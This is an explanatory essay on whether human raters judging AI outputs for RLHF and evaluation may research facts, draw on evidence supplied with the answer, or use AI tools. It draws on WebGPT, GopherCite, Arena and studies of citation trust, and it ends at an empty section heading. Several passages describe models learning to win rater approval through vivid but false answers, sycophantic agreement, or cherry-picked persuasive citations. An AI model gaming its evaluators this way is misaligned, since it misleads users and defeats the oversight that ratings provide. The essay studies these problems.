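# Should human raters of AI outputs be allowed to look things up while judging?

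## What human raters do and what they might consult

Companies that build AI systems pay people called raters to judge what those systems produce. Technical papers also call them labelers, annotators or feedback providers. In a typical task, a rater sees a request and two answers and chooses the better answer. Developers use these judgments to train new models and to evaluate finished ones. Raters often judge answers on subjects they know little about, and when they prefer a false answer to a true one, the error affects the training or evaluation. Developers have made different choices about whether raters may look things up before judging.

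### From a comparison to a trained model

A large language model first learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Several rounds of further training then turn it into an assistant. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons, which are judgments about which of two answers to the same request is better.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train the model on sample conversations until it reliably responds to requests. They then collect human raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a request with a single number. The reward model is usually a copy of the first model with a small extra layer. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning,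 a kind of training by trial and error, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters take part only in the second step. After that, the reward model scores answers in their place, on requests they never saw.

Suppose a user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European soccer championship, and which city hosted the final. One answer is "Spain lifted the trophy for a record fourth time, beating England 2–1 in a gripping final in Munich, where Mikel Oyarzabal struck the winner four minutes from the end." Another is "Spain won. The final was in Berlin." The first answer reads better and tells the user more, and its only error is the city. Since the user asked for the city, a rater who puts correctness first should prefer the second answer, which is plain but correct.

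Reward models usually rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. For a request x and two answers A and B, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, the number that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The higher A's reward is above B's, the more likely a rater is to prefer A. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance that the rater prefers A is 73%, and if it is three points higher, the chance is about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change it, and a single reward has no meaning without another to compare it to.

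Training adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the Berlin answer two points higher, which implies an 88% chance that a rater will prefer it. If the rater does, the penalty is 0.13 and training changes the rewards only slightly. If the rater mistakenly picks the Munich answer, the penalty is 2.13 and training shifts the rewards strongly toward that answer. The penalty doesn't depend on the rater's reasons. Over many similar comparisons, the reward model is more likely to learn that vivid, detailed answers win than that Munich staged the final.

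*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the formula as a workable approximation that does not require human values to be a single number, and treats the reward model as a proxy. Lambert cautions that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

Some developers have a single person judge each pair of answers, and others pay for several judgments of the same pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA gathered from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people judged each pair independently, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and averaged them. This guards against the occasional careless rater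 but doesn't correct an error that most raters share, and it can remove the judgment that was right. If four out of five raters accept Munich without checking and the fifth knows it is wrong, the filter drops the fifth judgment as an outlier.

Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but the raters' task is the same. AI systems now also supply many comparisons. Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models, but that the industry still treats good human data as a competitive advantage.

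Human raters make the same kind of judgment when grading finished models. On Arena, a public website, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In other evaluations, raters judge one answer at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters decided whether 1,918 individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers scored the raters against existing gold labels, the answers they treated as correct, which came from other, more carefully chosen human raters.

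### Fact and taste in one verdict

A rater could check any report of the final to see whether it took place in Munich or Berlin, but much of what raters judge can't be looked up. Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates several kinds of question that raters commonly receive under one heading. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, so a rater's opinion is worth only as much as the knowledge behind it. Whether the model should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would largely leave that choice to the company. Whether it is offensive to repeat the swearing in a pop song depends on what a community thinks, which is partly a factual question because a good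 opinion survey would help answer it. But if the developer wants to learn what a cross-section of people find offensive, raters who first read up on other people's views are not giving quite what the developer asked for.

A single overall comparison combines all of this. Wang and colleagues asked their raters to explain each preference in a sentence or two, then counted how many explanations used certain words. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the explanations, words about clarity and coherence in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%, with some explanations counted in more than one category. For science and mathematics tasks, 62.4% mentioned correctness. The true shares are probably higher, because the count covered only a short list of common words.

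The written guidelines told raters to weigh overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length or complexity only to break a tie. Raters also scored each answer separately for correctness and clarity, but they gave their preference as a single number. A rater who prefers the Munich answer for its prose therefore gives the same label as one who prefers it because they believe the final was in Munich. A quick search would correct the second rater's belief but might not change the first rater's choice.

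Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions for separate qualities, with raters and instructions chosen for each. Developers who did this could also allow research for the factual questions alone. When raters make one overall comparison, a rule on looking things up applies to the whole judgment, including the parts that no source can improve.

### Four degrees of access

The strictest arrangement is closed-book judging, in which raters have only the answers and what they already know. A careful rater of the Euro 2024 pair would still notice that the answers name different cities, so at least one must be wrong. A rater who saw only one answer would not have that warning. A soccer fan may remember that the final was in Berlin, but anyone else has to go by plausibility. Munich is quite plausible because it hosted the opening match and Spain's semi-final, and the Munich answer also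 reads as if its writer watched the game.

With supplied evidence, the rater also sees quotations or sources that come with the answer but does not look for others. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had their question-answering model collect such quotations so that raters could skip independent research, which they called "difficult and subjective". The rater then has to match claims to text. If the Munich answer comes with a line from a report of the final, the rater can easily see the mismatch. But suppose the line says that Spain won 2–1 in Munich, which is true of the semi-final against France five days before the final. The rater now has a genuine source that seems to confirm a false statement, and the rule does not allow the rater to check it against other sources.

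Open-book judging lets raters do their own research. Wang and colleagues encouraged theirs to check facts with a search engine, using freely available sources. If an answer says Spain won the Euro 2024 final 2–1 in Munich, a rater who looks up the venue will quickly find that the match was in Berlin. The rater can also check the claim that it was a record fourth title, even if nobody has supplied evidence for it. The result still depends on the rater, who may not think to check the city, or may search for "Spain 2–1 Munich" and find the semi-final instead.

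Researchers do not always count looking things up as help. The raters whom Jain and colleagues call "unassisted" could research online but did not have the AI tool, so their results do not measure closed-book judging. Other studies that compare a new aid with raters "working alone" can be misread in the same way.

The most permissive rule also allows AI assistance, meaning material from an AI system that the rater sees openly and with permission. The tool that Jain and colleagues built broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, selected quotations, reasoned about them and labeled the sentence accurate or not, with a measure of its confidence. The researchers varied how much of this output raters saw. A rater who sees only search results and quotations still has to decide what they prove about Munich, whereas one who sees the word "inaccurate" beside the Munich answer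 can agree without reading anything. If the tool has mixed up the two matches, the same word may appear beside the Berlin answer, and the rater will catch the mistake only by doing the checking the tool was supposed to save them.

Covert use, meaning undisclosed use of a language model, can occur under any of these arrangements. Wang and colleagues allowed web search but prohibited language models, and the two firms that managed their raters took several measures to enforce the ban. Where a developer permits an AI tool, a rater can still consult a different one without disclosing it. If a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the resulting label looks like any other.

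### The question and the points in dispute

People disagree about whether raters should judge from what they already know, from evidence they are given, or with free use of the web and AI tools. The disagreement is largely about four things.

Looking things up should make raters' factual judgments more accurate, so that more of them match the gold label, but raters can also find the wrong page or trust a bad one. Researchers call it over-reliance when a source makes a judgment worse than it would have been without it. Much of the evidence comes from people checking news stories, who judge one claim at a time and have little need to consider style, so it applies only partly to comparisons of AI answers.

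People who see a suggestion before making up their own minds tend to be drawn toward it, an effect called anchoring. This matters even when the suggestion is usually right, because developers often combine several raters' judgments of an item by majority vote, which works best when the raters make different mistakes. If five raters have all read the same tool's verdict, their combined judgment may be little more informative than one rater's.

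Raters who covertly use chatbots can contaminate the data, because a developer who thinks it is paying for human judgment may train its next model on the habits of an existing one. It is unclear which rule makes this more likely. A ban on all outside help may tempt a rater who is stuck to use a chatbot anyway, while a permissive rule may make chatbots feel like a normal part of the job.

Searching also costs money, because the developer pays for the rater's time. The same money could buy quick judgments from more raters or on more pairs. The search for the Euro 2024 question is short, but checking a long answer about tax law or kidney disease could take most of an hour, and the rater might still not be sure.

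## The case for judging without outside help

Developers who have raters judge unaided seldom defend the practice on principle. They ask which answer is better and expect no research. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered an early public collection of comparisons this way. Raters used their own intuitions about which answer was more helpful. The researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers whose web links did not work.

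*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on simulating human feedback, instructed its raters to decide by their own judgment and preference. On Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, voters pick whichever answer "best fits your needs", according to the site's *How It Works* guide. The guide has no rule for or against looking things up.

Outright bans are harder to find. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) barred raters from using the internet and other fact-checking tools, but only to learn how well people can supervise a model in fields where they are not experts. They concluded that developers need methods that go beyond unaided judgment. NVIDIA's raters, by contrast, could search the web, and raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, could use search engines and leading language models.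 The arguments for a closed-book rule therefore come partly from people who run voting sites and partly from researchers who study opinions.

### Recording what the rater prefers

If a comparison is supposed to record what a person prefers, looking things up may change the preference the developer wants to measure. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labeling, which surveys what each person believes, from prescriptive labeling, in which everyone applies one standard set out in the guidelines. The concern about research applies to descriptive labeling.

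Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) took the descriptive approach in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the answers, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. They also discouraged participants from having a language model write their survey responses. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which answers they liked. No source could settle those differences, and a rater who consulted one might shift toward its view.

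Opinion researchers have a similar worry about surveys of political knowledge. In *How Internet Search Undermines the Validity of Political Knowledge Measures*, Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2019) ran experiments in which they discouraged some respondents from seeking outside help and told others it was acceptable. They concluded that searching makes the measures less valid. *Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency* also argues that look-ups inflate the scores, though it grants that finding political information is a valuable skill in itself. The practical damage may be small. In *Cheating in Online Assessments of Political Knowledge*, Munzert and colleagues tracked respondents' behavior directly and found that look-ups were rare, with limited evidence that they distorted results.

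The comparison with surveys is imperfect. A knowledge survey measures what people already know, so looking things up defeats its purpose. A developer who shows raters the two Euro 2024 answers is not interested in what they remember about the tournament. If both answers correctly named Berlin and differed only in how vividly they told the story, the developer would want the rater's own reaction, and research could add nothing to it. But when one answer names Munich, a closed-book label depends partly on whether the rater follows soccer.

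Developers who ask for preferences don't always accept whatever raters happen to prefer. The *AlpacaFarm* team selected the 16 raters who agreed most with the researchers on a qualifying test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. Raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant only in borderline cases. Someone following such instructions is already trying to judge facts, whether or not they have the means to do it well.

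### Judging as users do

People who ask a chatbot a quick question probably don't check much of what it tells them. Raters who can't look things up are in a similar position, so their labels may predict more accurately what users will like than labels from raters who spent ten minutes on research.

LMArena's founders make a version of this argument. In a post introducing the company, LMArena describes its rankings as reflecting how people actually use AI and tells voters, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" LMArena adds in its *FAQ* that evaluation should reflect lived experience and "not just expert opinion". The site can reasonably claim to be realistic, because its voters write their own requests and know what they wanted. Paid raters usually judge answers to a stranger's request, so keeping them off the web reproduces only part of a user's situation.

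In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested how much unaided voters miss. They gave pairs of answers from a sample of past votes to Berkeley graduate students, whom they called experts and asked to check facts carefully with a search engine or other sources. When GPT-4-Turbo competed against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the public agreed with the two experts 73% and 78% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. When it competed against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the public agreed with the experts 74% and 83% of the time, and the experts with each other 79%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters' mistakes and to factual errors that voters overlooked, and the experts' own disagreements mostly to requests with no right answer.

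Voters and experts favored the same model in both contests, but its lead was smaller among voters. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the public's votes, compared with 89% and 87% of the experts' judgments. The experts may also have read more carefully than the public, so searching may not explain the whole difference.

Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human data labeling, is much harsher about Arena. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, roughly twice the highest rate at which either Berkeley expert disagreed with the public. Some of those disagreements may be matters of taste, but at least one vote was plainly an error. The voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. With more care, the voter could have caught the mistake using school geometry,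 without looking anything up.

In the Euro 2024 case, a closed-book rater who picks the Munich answer may predict users' choices perfectly. That prediction is useful to a company that wants to know which answer people will like at first sight. But a user who later plans a tour of the stadium will discover the mistake, and the rater's label won't reflect the user's disappointment. The argument from real use is much stronger when the answers differ only in tone, because the first impression is then most of what there is to measure.

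### Mistakes that cancel out

Several raters can be more accurate together than any one of them if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose five raters judge the Euro 2024 pair independently, and each has a 60% chance of preferring the Berlin answer. The majority will prefer it 68% of the time. With 101 such raters, that rises to about 98%. The gain can disappear if they all rely on the same web page or chatbot.

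Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that crowdsourcing, or collecting data from many people online, assumes that workers contribute diverse and independent input. They surveyed researchers about workers' use of language models. Of the 127 who described its effects on research data, 24 mentioned that responses become more alike. These answers concern written text, but raters who copy their choices from one chatbot would lose independence in the same way.

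Keeping raters off the web doesn't guarantee independence, though, because the Munich answer can mislead many of them in the same way. Pooling more judgments then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing Berlin, a majority of five will choose it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues studied this danger using 266 misconceptions, many of them from a test of common falsehoods and a podcast about health fads. For each misconception, five raters chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. Sharma and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, pooling more people's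 preferences and giving raters assistance.

Accuracy can also matter more than independence. If searching raises each rater's chance of being right to 80% but makes all of them err on the same questions, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Matching that would take 17 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had at most five judgments per pair. Bai and colleagues found at one stage that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of their data, which is a small group for averaging out individual errors.

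When answers differ only in tone or values, there may be no errors for pooling to cancel. Independence still matters, because if five raters repeat one columnist's view of abortion, the developer learns the columnist's view instead of theirs. But the usual reason for pooling, that differences between raters are noise, doesn't apply when the developer wants to preserve each rater's preference. Röttger and colleagues point out that a majority vote over people's beliefs hides disagreements that the descriptive approach is meant to record.

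### A task that others can repeat

Every closed-book rater sees the same request and the same two answers. Searches introduce more variation because raters type different words, results change from week to week, and some raters give up sooner than others. A second team could therefore reproduce the materials of a closed-book study more easily.

Researchers can use Arena's votes to test whether unaided judgments are also stable over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes declaring both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The rise also appeared within the votes of the same person, so fussier new voters cannot fully explain it. Among votes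 that named a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

Unaided raters therefore seem fairly consistent when judging which answer is better, but much less consistent when judging whether an answer is good enough. The researchers could correct most of the drift by estimating it from votes on other models that had not changed. A developer who collects only comparisons has less drift to correct.

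Agreement between raters depends heavily on their guidelines, which are a separate matter from access to the web. Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. On average, raters agreed 74% of the time when they gave their personal view, 73% when they had only a short definition, and 94% when they had detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines produced this consistency by telling people to set their own views aside, so a developer who uses them to standardize the task can't also claim to be recording each person's untouched preference.

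Open-book raters can be consistent too. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgments, though removing those judgments raises the figure by design. Bai and colleagues' raters, who had few instructions and did little checking, agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The two figures use different measures, but they provide no evidence that closed-book judging makes raters agree.

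For the Euro 2024 pair, research should make the judgment easier to repeat. A rater who watched the final may have forgotten two years later that it was played in Berlin, but match reports will still name the city. For a question about values, research is more likely to make the judgment harder to repeat, since raters who read different articles may come back with different opinions.

### When researchers accept outside help

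Velutharambath and colleagues also asked researchers when it could be acceptable for crowdworkers to use language models. Of the 120 who gave a substantive answer, 11.7% said never. Some reasoned that if a model's output is good enough, researchers don't need human workers. Another 50.8% said limited help might be acceptable in some situations, most often for polishing language, and 33.3% accepted the use of models in studies of how people use or interact with AI.

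The researchers advise restricting language models where a study aims to measure attitudes, behavior or personal experience, or where cultural differences matter. They see less harm in controlled use when the task concerns information that people can look up, and they recommend that workers disclose what they used. In the Euro 2024 example, help finding the venue threatens the data less than help deciding which answer is more enjoyable.

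Fewer respondents supported that line than the overall figures suggest. Only 10 of the 120 named factual tasks as an acceptable case, though others mentioned related ones such as web search. The survey was about written responses and language models, and most respondents worked in engineering fields that include language technology. It is evidence of how researchers think about the purpose of a study, but only indirect evidence on whether a rater comparing two answers should use a search engine.

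### Preferences that rest on a mistake

The most serious objection to closed-book judging is that people may not stand by a preference once they learn that it rests on a false belief. A rater who chose the Munich answer because it seemed to give the right city wanted a correct answer, and will probably want to change their vote if they learn that the final was in Berlin.

Kirk and colleagues are committed to recording individual views, but they concede that people's preferences may go against their own interests when they lack information. Their survey gives some reason to think that raters would accept correction, since participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. However, these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing a model, so a general wish for accuracy doesn't prove that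 a particular person would give up a livelier answer for a more accurate one.

A defender of uninformed preferences can also ask who decides what raters ought to know. That is easy to settle for a question about the venue of a soccer final, but on abortion almost any reading list favors somebody, and a developer could shape the "informed" preference by choosing the sources. This is a good reason to be careful about letting raters look things up when they judge answers on contested values, but it does little to justify a vote for Munich as the venue of the final.

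Defenders also reply that somebody else can check the facts. Bai and colleagues hoped that methods independent of human feedback would help make models honest, since "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment". In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of people looked for errors with Google or Wikipedia, while another gave overall scores. Nobody could do both jobs, so the search for errors could not influence the overall scores.

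This arrangement protects the rater's first reaction, but someone else must do the research. The developer must then decide how much a wrong city should count against a livelier answer, and make sure the correction is used in training. If the reward model is trained only on the overall comparison, a vote for the Munich answer will still train it to favor Munich, even if fact-checkers have marked the error.

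## The case for judging only against evidence supplied with the answer

Raters can check facts without doing any research if someone else has done it for them. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to do this research. The model, WebGPT, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to search Bing, open pages and save passages. It then wrote an answer from the saved passages, and raters saw those passages next to the answer. Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things such as why some words count as swear words.

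### How WebGPT's raters compared two answers

Raters followed a procedure with seven steps:

1. Read the question. If it makes no sense or should not be answered, flag it and skip the rest.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Go through the answer's claims, marking how much support each has and whether it is relevant to the question.
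5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for useful information and for coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

A claim had support if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to check whether it was true, although the researchers did not forbid it. Suppose the Munich answer about the Euro 2024 final came with a passage that gave the score but no city, while the Berlin answer quoted a match report naming the stadium. A rater who knew nothing about soccer could mark "Munich" as unsupported and prefer the Berlin answer. Unsupported information came first among the criteria for the overall rating, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and finally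 irrelevant material.

Raters could skip much of this. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only a tenth of their tasks, and the rest required only the final rating. OpenAI trained the reward model on the final rating alone, after merging "much better" with "better". Nakano and colleagues tried training on some of the other annotations too, but this did not make the reward model significantly more accurate. The reward model therefore learned which answer raters preferred after seeing the references, not which claims they had found unsupported.

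The team collected 21,548 comparisons, which took about ten minutes each. Fifty-six contractors, most with a university degree, did the project's rating and demonstration work, and five of them supplied about half the data. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person called the answers equal and the other picked a winner.

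### What the references were meant to improve

Nakano and colleagues expected references to make feedback more accurate. A claim may be technical, vague or partly subjective, and deciding whether it is true often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Deciding whether a passage supports the claim is much easier. They also expected feedback to be less noisy, because a developer can write clearer instructions for checking support than for checking truth. When raters agree more often, the reward model can learn more from each comparison.

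These arguments are plausible, but the project did not test them directly. A direct test would have two groups of raters judge the same answers, one with references and one without, and compare both groups' judgments with gold labels. The 74% agreement with researchers is higher than the 63% that Anthropic reported for raters who did little fact-checking, but the two projects used different questions and may have counted agreement differently. WebGPT's raters also had much more detailed instructions, which can raise agreement on their own.

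### The opposite rule in the same project

OpenAI's researchers told a different set of raters to use a search engine. These raters compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which do not usually include citations. The researchers removed the references from WebGPT's answers so that raters couldn't use them to guess which answer the model wrote. They also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, so they hired new contractors who had not seen the long instructions and gave them a much shorter set. They told these contractors to fact-check any claim that wasn't obvious to them, because answers might contain subtle errors or inventions.

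With the references gone, these raters could only search or rely on what they knew. They preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the Reddit answers 69% of the time. Under the original rule, raters preferred the same model's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers people had written using the same browser. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% figure more meaningful, partly because they thought raters would struggle to judge accuracy without references even if they could search. The percentages don't show which rule produces better judgments, because the model's answers were compared with different human answers under each rule.

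The episode does show that judging against supplied evidence works best when both answers come with some. A developer who wants to compare a model that cites sources with one that doesn't, or with ordinary human writing, needs another rule for checking facts.

### GopherCite's stricter version

DeepMind built a similar system called GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite passed each question to Google Search and produced a short answer with one quotation. The software could force the quotation to match its source word for word, which stopped the model from inventing quotations but not from choosing misleading ones.

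Before choosing between two answers, raters checked whether each was "plausible" and "supported." An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater needed any more information or knew it was false. Raters were supposed to prefer an answer with both qualities to one that lacked either. Otherwise they could use their own preference, though they were somewhat encouraged to favor helpful, fluent answers that gave them less to read.

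WebGPT's raters did not have to do research, but Menick and colleagues told GopherCite's raters to use only the information in the rating app and no outside tools such as Google Search. The app showed the title of the source page but not its web address, and raters judging Wikipedia quotations had to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. In WebGPT, common knowledge could make up for a missing reference, whereas GopherCite's raters could use their own knowledge to reject an answer but not to accept one with a weak quotation. A soccer fan would therefore reject the Munich answer even if it quoted a report of the semi-final there.

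On 115 short factual questions, raters found the answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for answers and passages chosen by people. On 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", GopherCite scored 67%. The system could also be set to decline a question when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined about 30% of questions, its results on the rest rose above 90% for the factual questions and above 80% for the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, so the reward model's scores helped predict which answers raters would reject. All these figures measure how often an answer satisfied people who saw only the supplied quotation, not how often it was right.

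### When a supported answer is false

Menick and colleagues showed the difference with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

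Overall, 59% of GopherCite's answers on this test counted as plausible and supported. Raters then judged the same answers without the quotations, using a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22% both truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, which cited nothing, scored about the same on that combined measure but was truthful more often, at 31% against GopherCite's 22%. This is probably partly because GopherCite almost always attempted an answer, and the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful.

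The test is deliberately hard, and it takes answers literally. Someone who says that Red Bull gives you wings is usually joking, and the raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't true. But Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem, that the model may find nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Few people would publish a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow. A model would also have to quote the occupation of every US president to support the statement that none was ever an AI researcher. A rule that rewards only what a short quotation can prove will sometimes favor a false answer that has a source over a true answer that lacks one.

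WebGPT did better on the same set of questions. Its best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and every WebGPT model was truthful more often than the GPT-3 models the team tested. Nakano and colleagues attribute this partly to Bing's filtering and partly to their instructions, which favored reliable sources. Even so, one of WebGPT's answers was that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The two systems differed in too many ways to show that rating the trustworthiness of sources explains WebGPT's better results, but a rater who must consider the source at least has a chance to notice that it is an advertisement or a novel.

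### References chosen to convince

The WebGPT researchers acknowledged that their method also gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence.

Suppose five trials have tested whether a supplement prevents colds, and only one found that it does. An answer that recommends the supplement and quotes the one successful trial could pass every step of WebGPT's procedure, since the source may be a respected journal and the quotation may match the claim exactly. The rater won't learn about the other four trials unless the competing answer mentions them.

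A reward model trained on raters' judgments can then make a rare flaw common. The best WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If one answer in 20 relied on a persuasive but one-sided quotation, the 64 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such answer. A reward model that had learned from raters to score these answers highly would select one for nearly every question.

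Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. They wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, some skeptical, some neutral and some that took the false belief for granted. WebGPT seemed to answer the last kind inaccurately more often, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

Later systems often presented one side of an argument too. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which browse the web at length and write a report with citations. Their test included 168 debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. The deep research version of OpenAI's GPT-5 gave one-sided answers 55% of the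 time, and Microsoft's Copilot in "Think Deeper" mode did so 95% of the time.

The audit doesn't show that raters were to blame for the slanted answers, because slanted questions encourage such answers and the audit did not examine how the companies had trained their systems. But a rater who saw only the evidence in these answers would often have seen evidence for only one side.

### Whether citations persuade people who don't check them

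Supplied evidence can also do harm if raters are impressed by it but don't read it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, studied four early AI search engines. Their annotators first rated how helpful each answer seemed, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5, and then compared its citations with the cited pages. But on average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

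Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest helpfulness score, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest helpfulness score. Across all four engines the correlation was −0.96. Four data points are very few, though, and Liu and colleagues suggest that annotators were not simply misled by bad citations. Engines that copied closely from web pages tended to cite them accurately, but the copied text often failed to answer the question.

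In the spring of 2025, many more people voted on cited answers for *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry formula.

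The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in either kind, on the study's scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations made no significant difference. These are only correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons. Still, the researchers were concerned enough about the effect that they switched off citations when they tested a searching model against its non-searching version on the general Arena site.

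Randomized experiments give better evidence of cause. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of US adults. Adding reference links increased trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In separate analyses of the nine topics, references significantly raised trust on only three.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even these random citations raised trust compared with no citations, although valid ones raised it more. Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address, but they did so for only about 10% of answers with citations.

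None of these people were asked to check whether a source supported a claim before judging the answer. When Liu and colleagues asked annotators to do this, the annotators found many faulty citations, and pairs of them agreed on more than 82% of judgments in a repeated sample. People can evidently judge support when the task requires it. The risk is greater when a developer displays citations but collects only an overall preference, which was all WebGPT's raters had to provide in nine out of ten tasks for most of the project.

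### Letting another model quote the other side

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both proposed debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. One model looks for evidence for a claim, another looks for evidence against it, and the rater decides between them without searching. In the supplement example, the second model would be rewarded for quoting the four failed trials. Debate could also help with claims that no single quotation can prove. A rater could accept that no US president was an AI researcher if a model rewarded for finding one had failed to do so.

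Neither team tried this with its own raters, though other researchers have since tested debate-style help. Debate depends on the opposing model finding the best contrary evidence, and on a rater who can weigh two sets of quotations about an unfamiliar subject. Weighing them is harder than checking whether one passage matches one claim, so debate loses some of the simplicity that made supplied evidence attractive. Menick and colleagues also doubted that debate would be enough for questions on which society has no consensus.

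### Rating cited answers in 2025 and 2026

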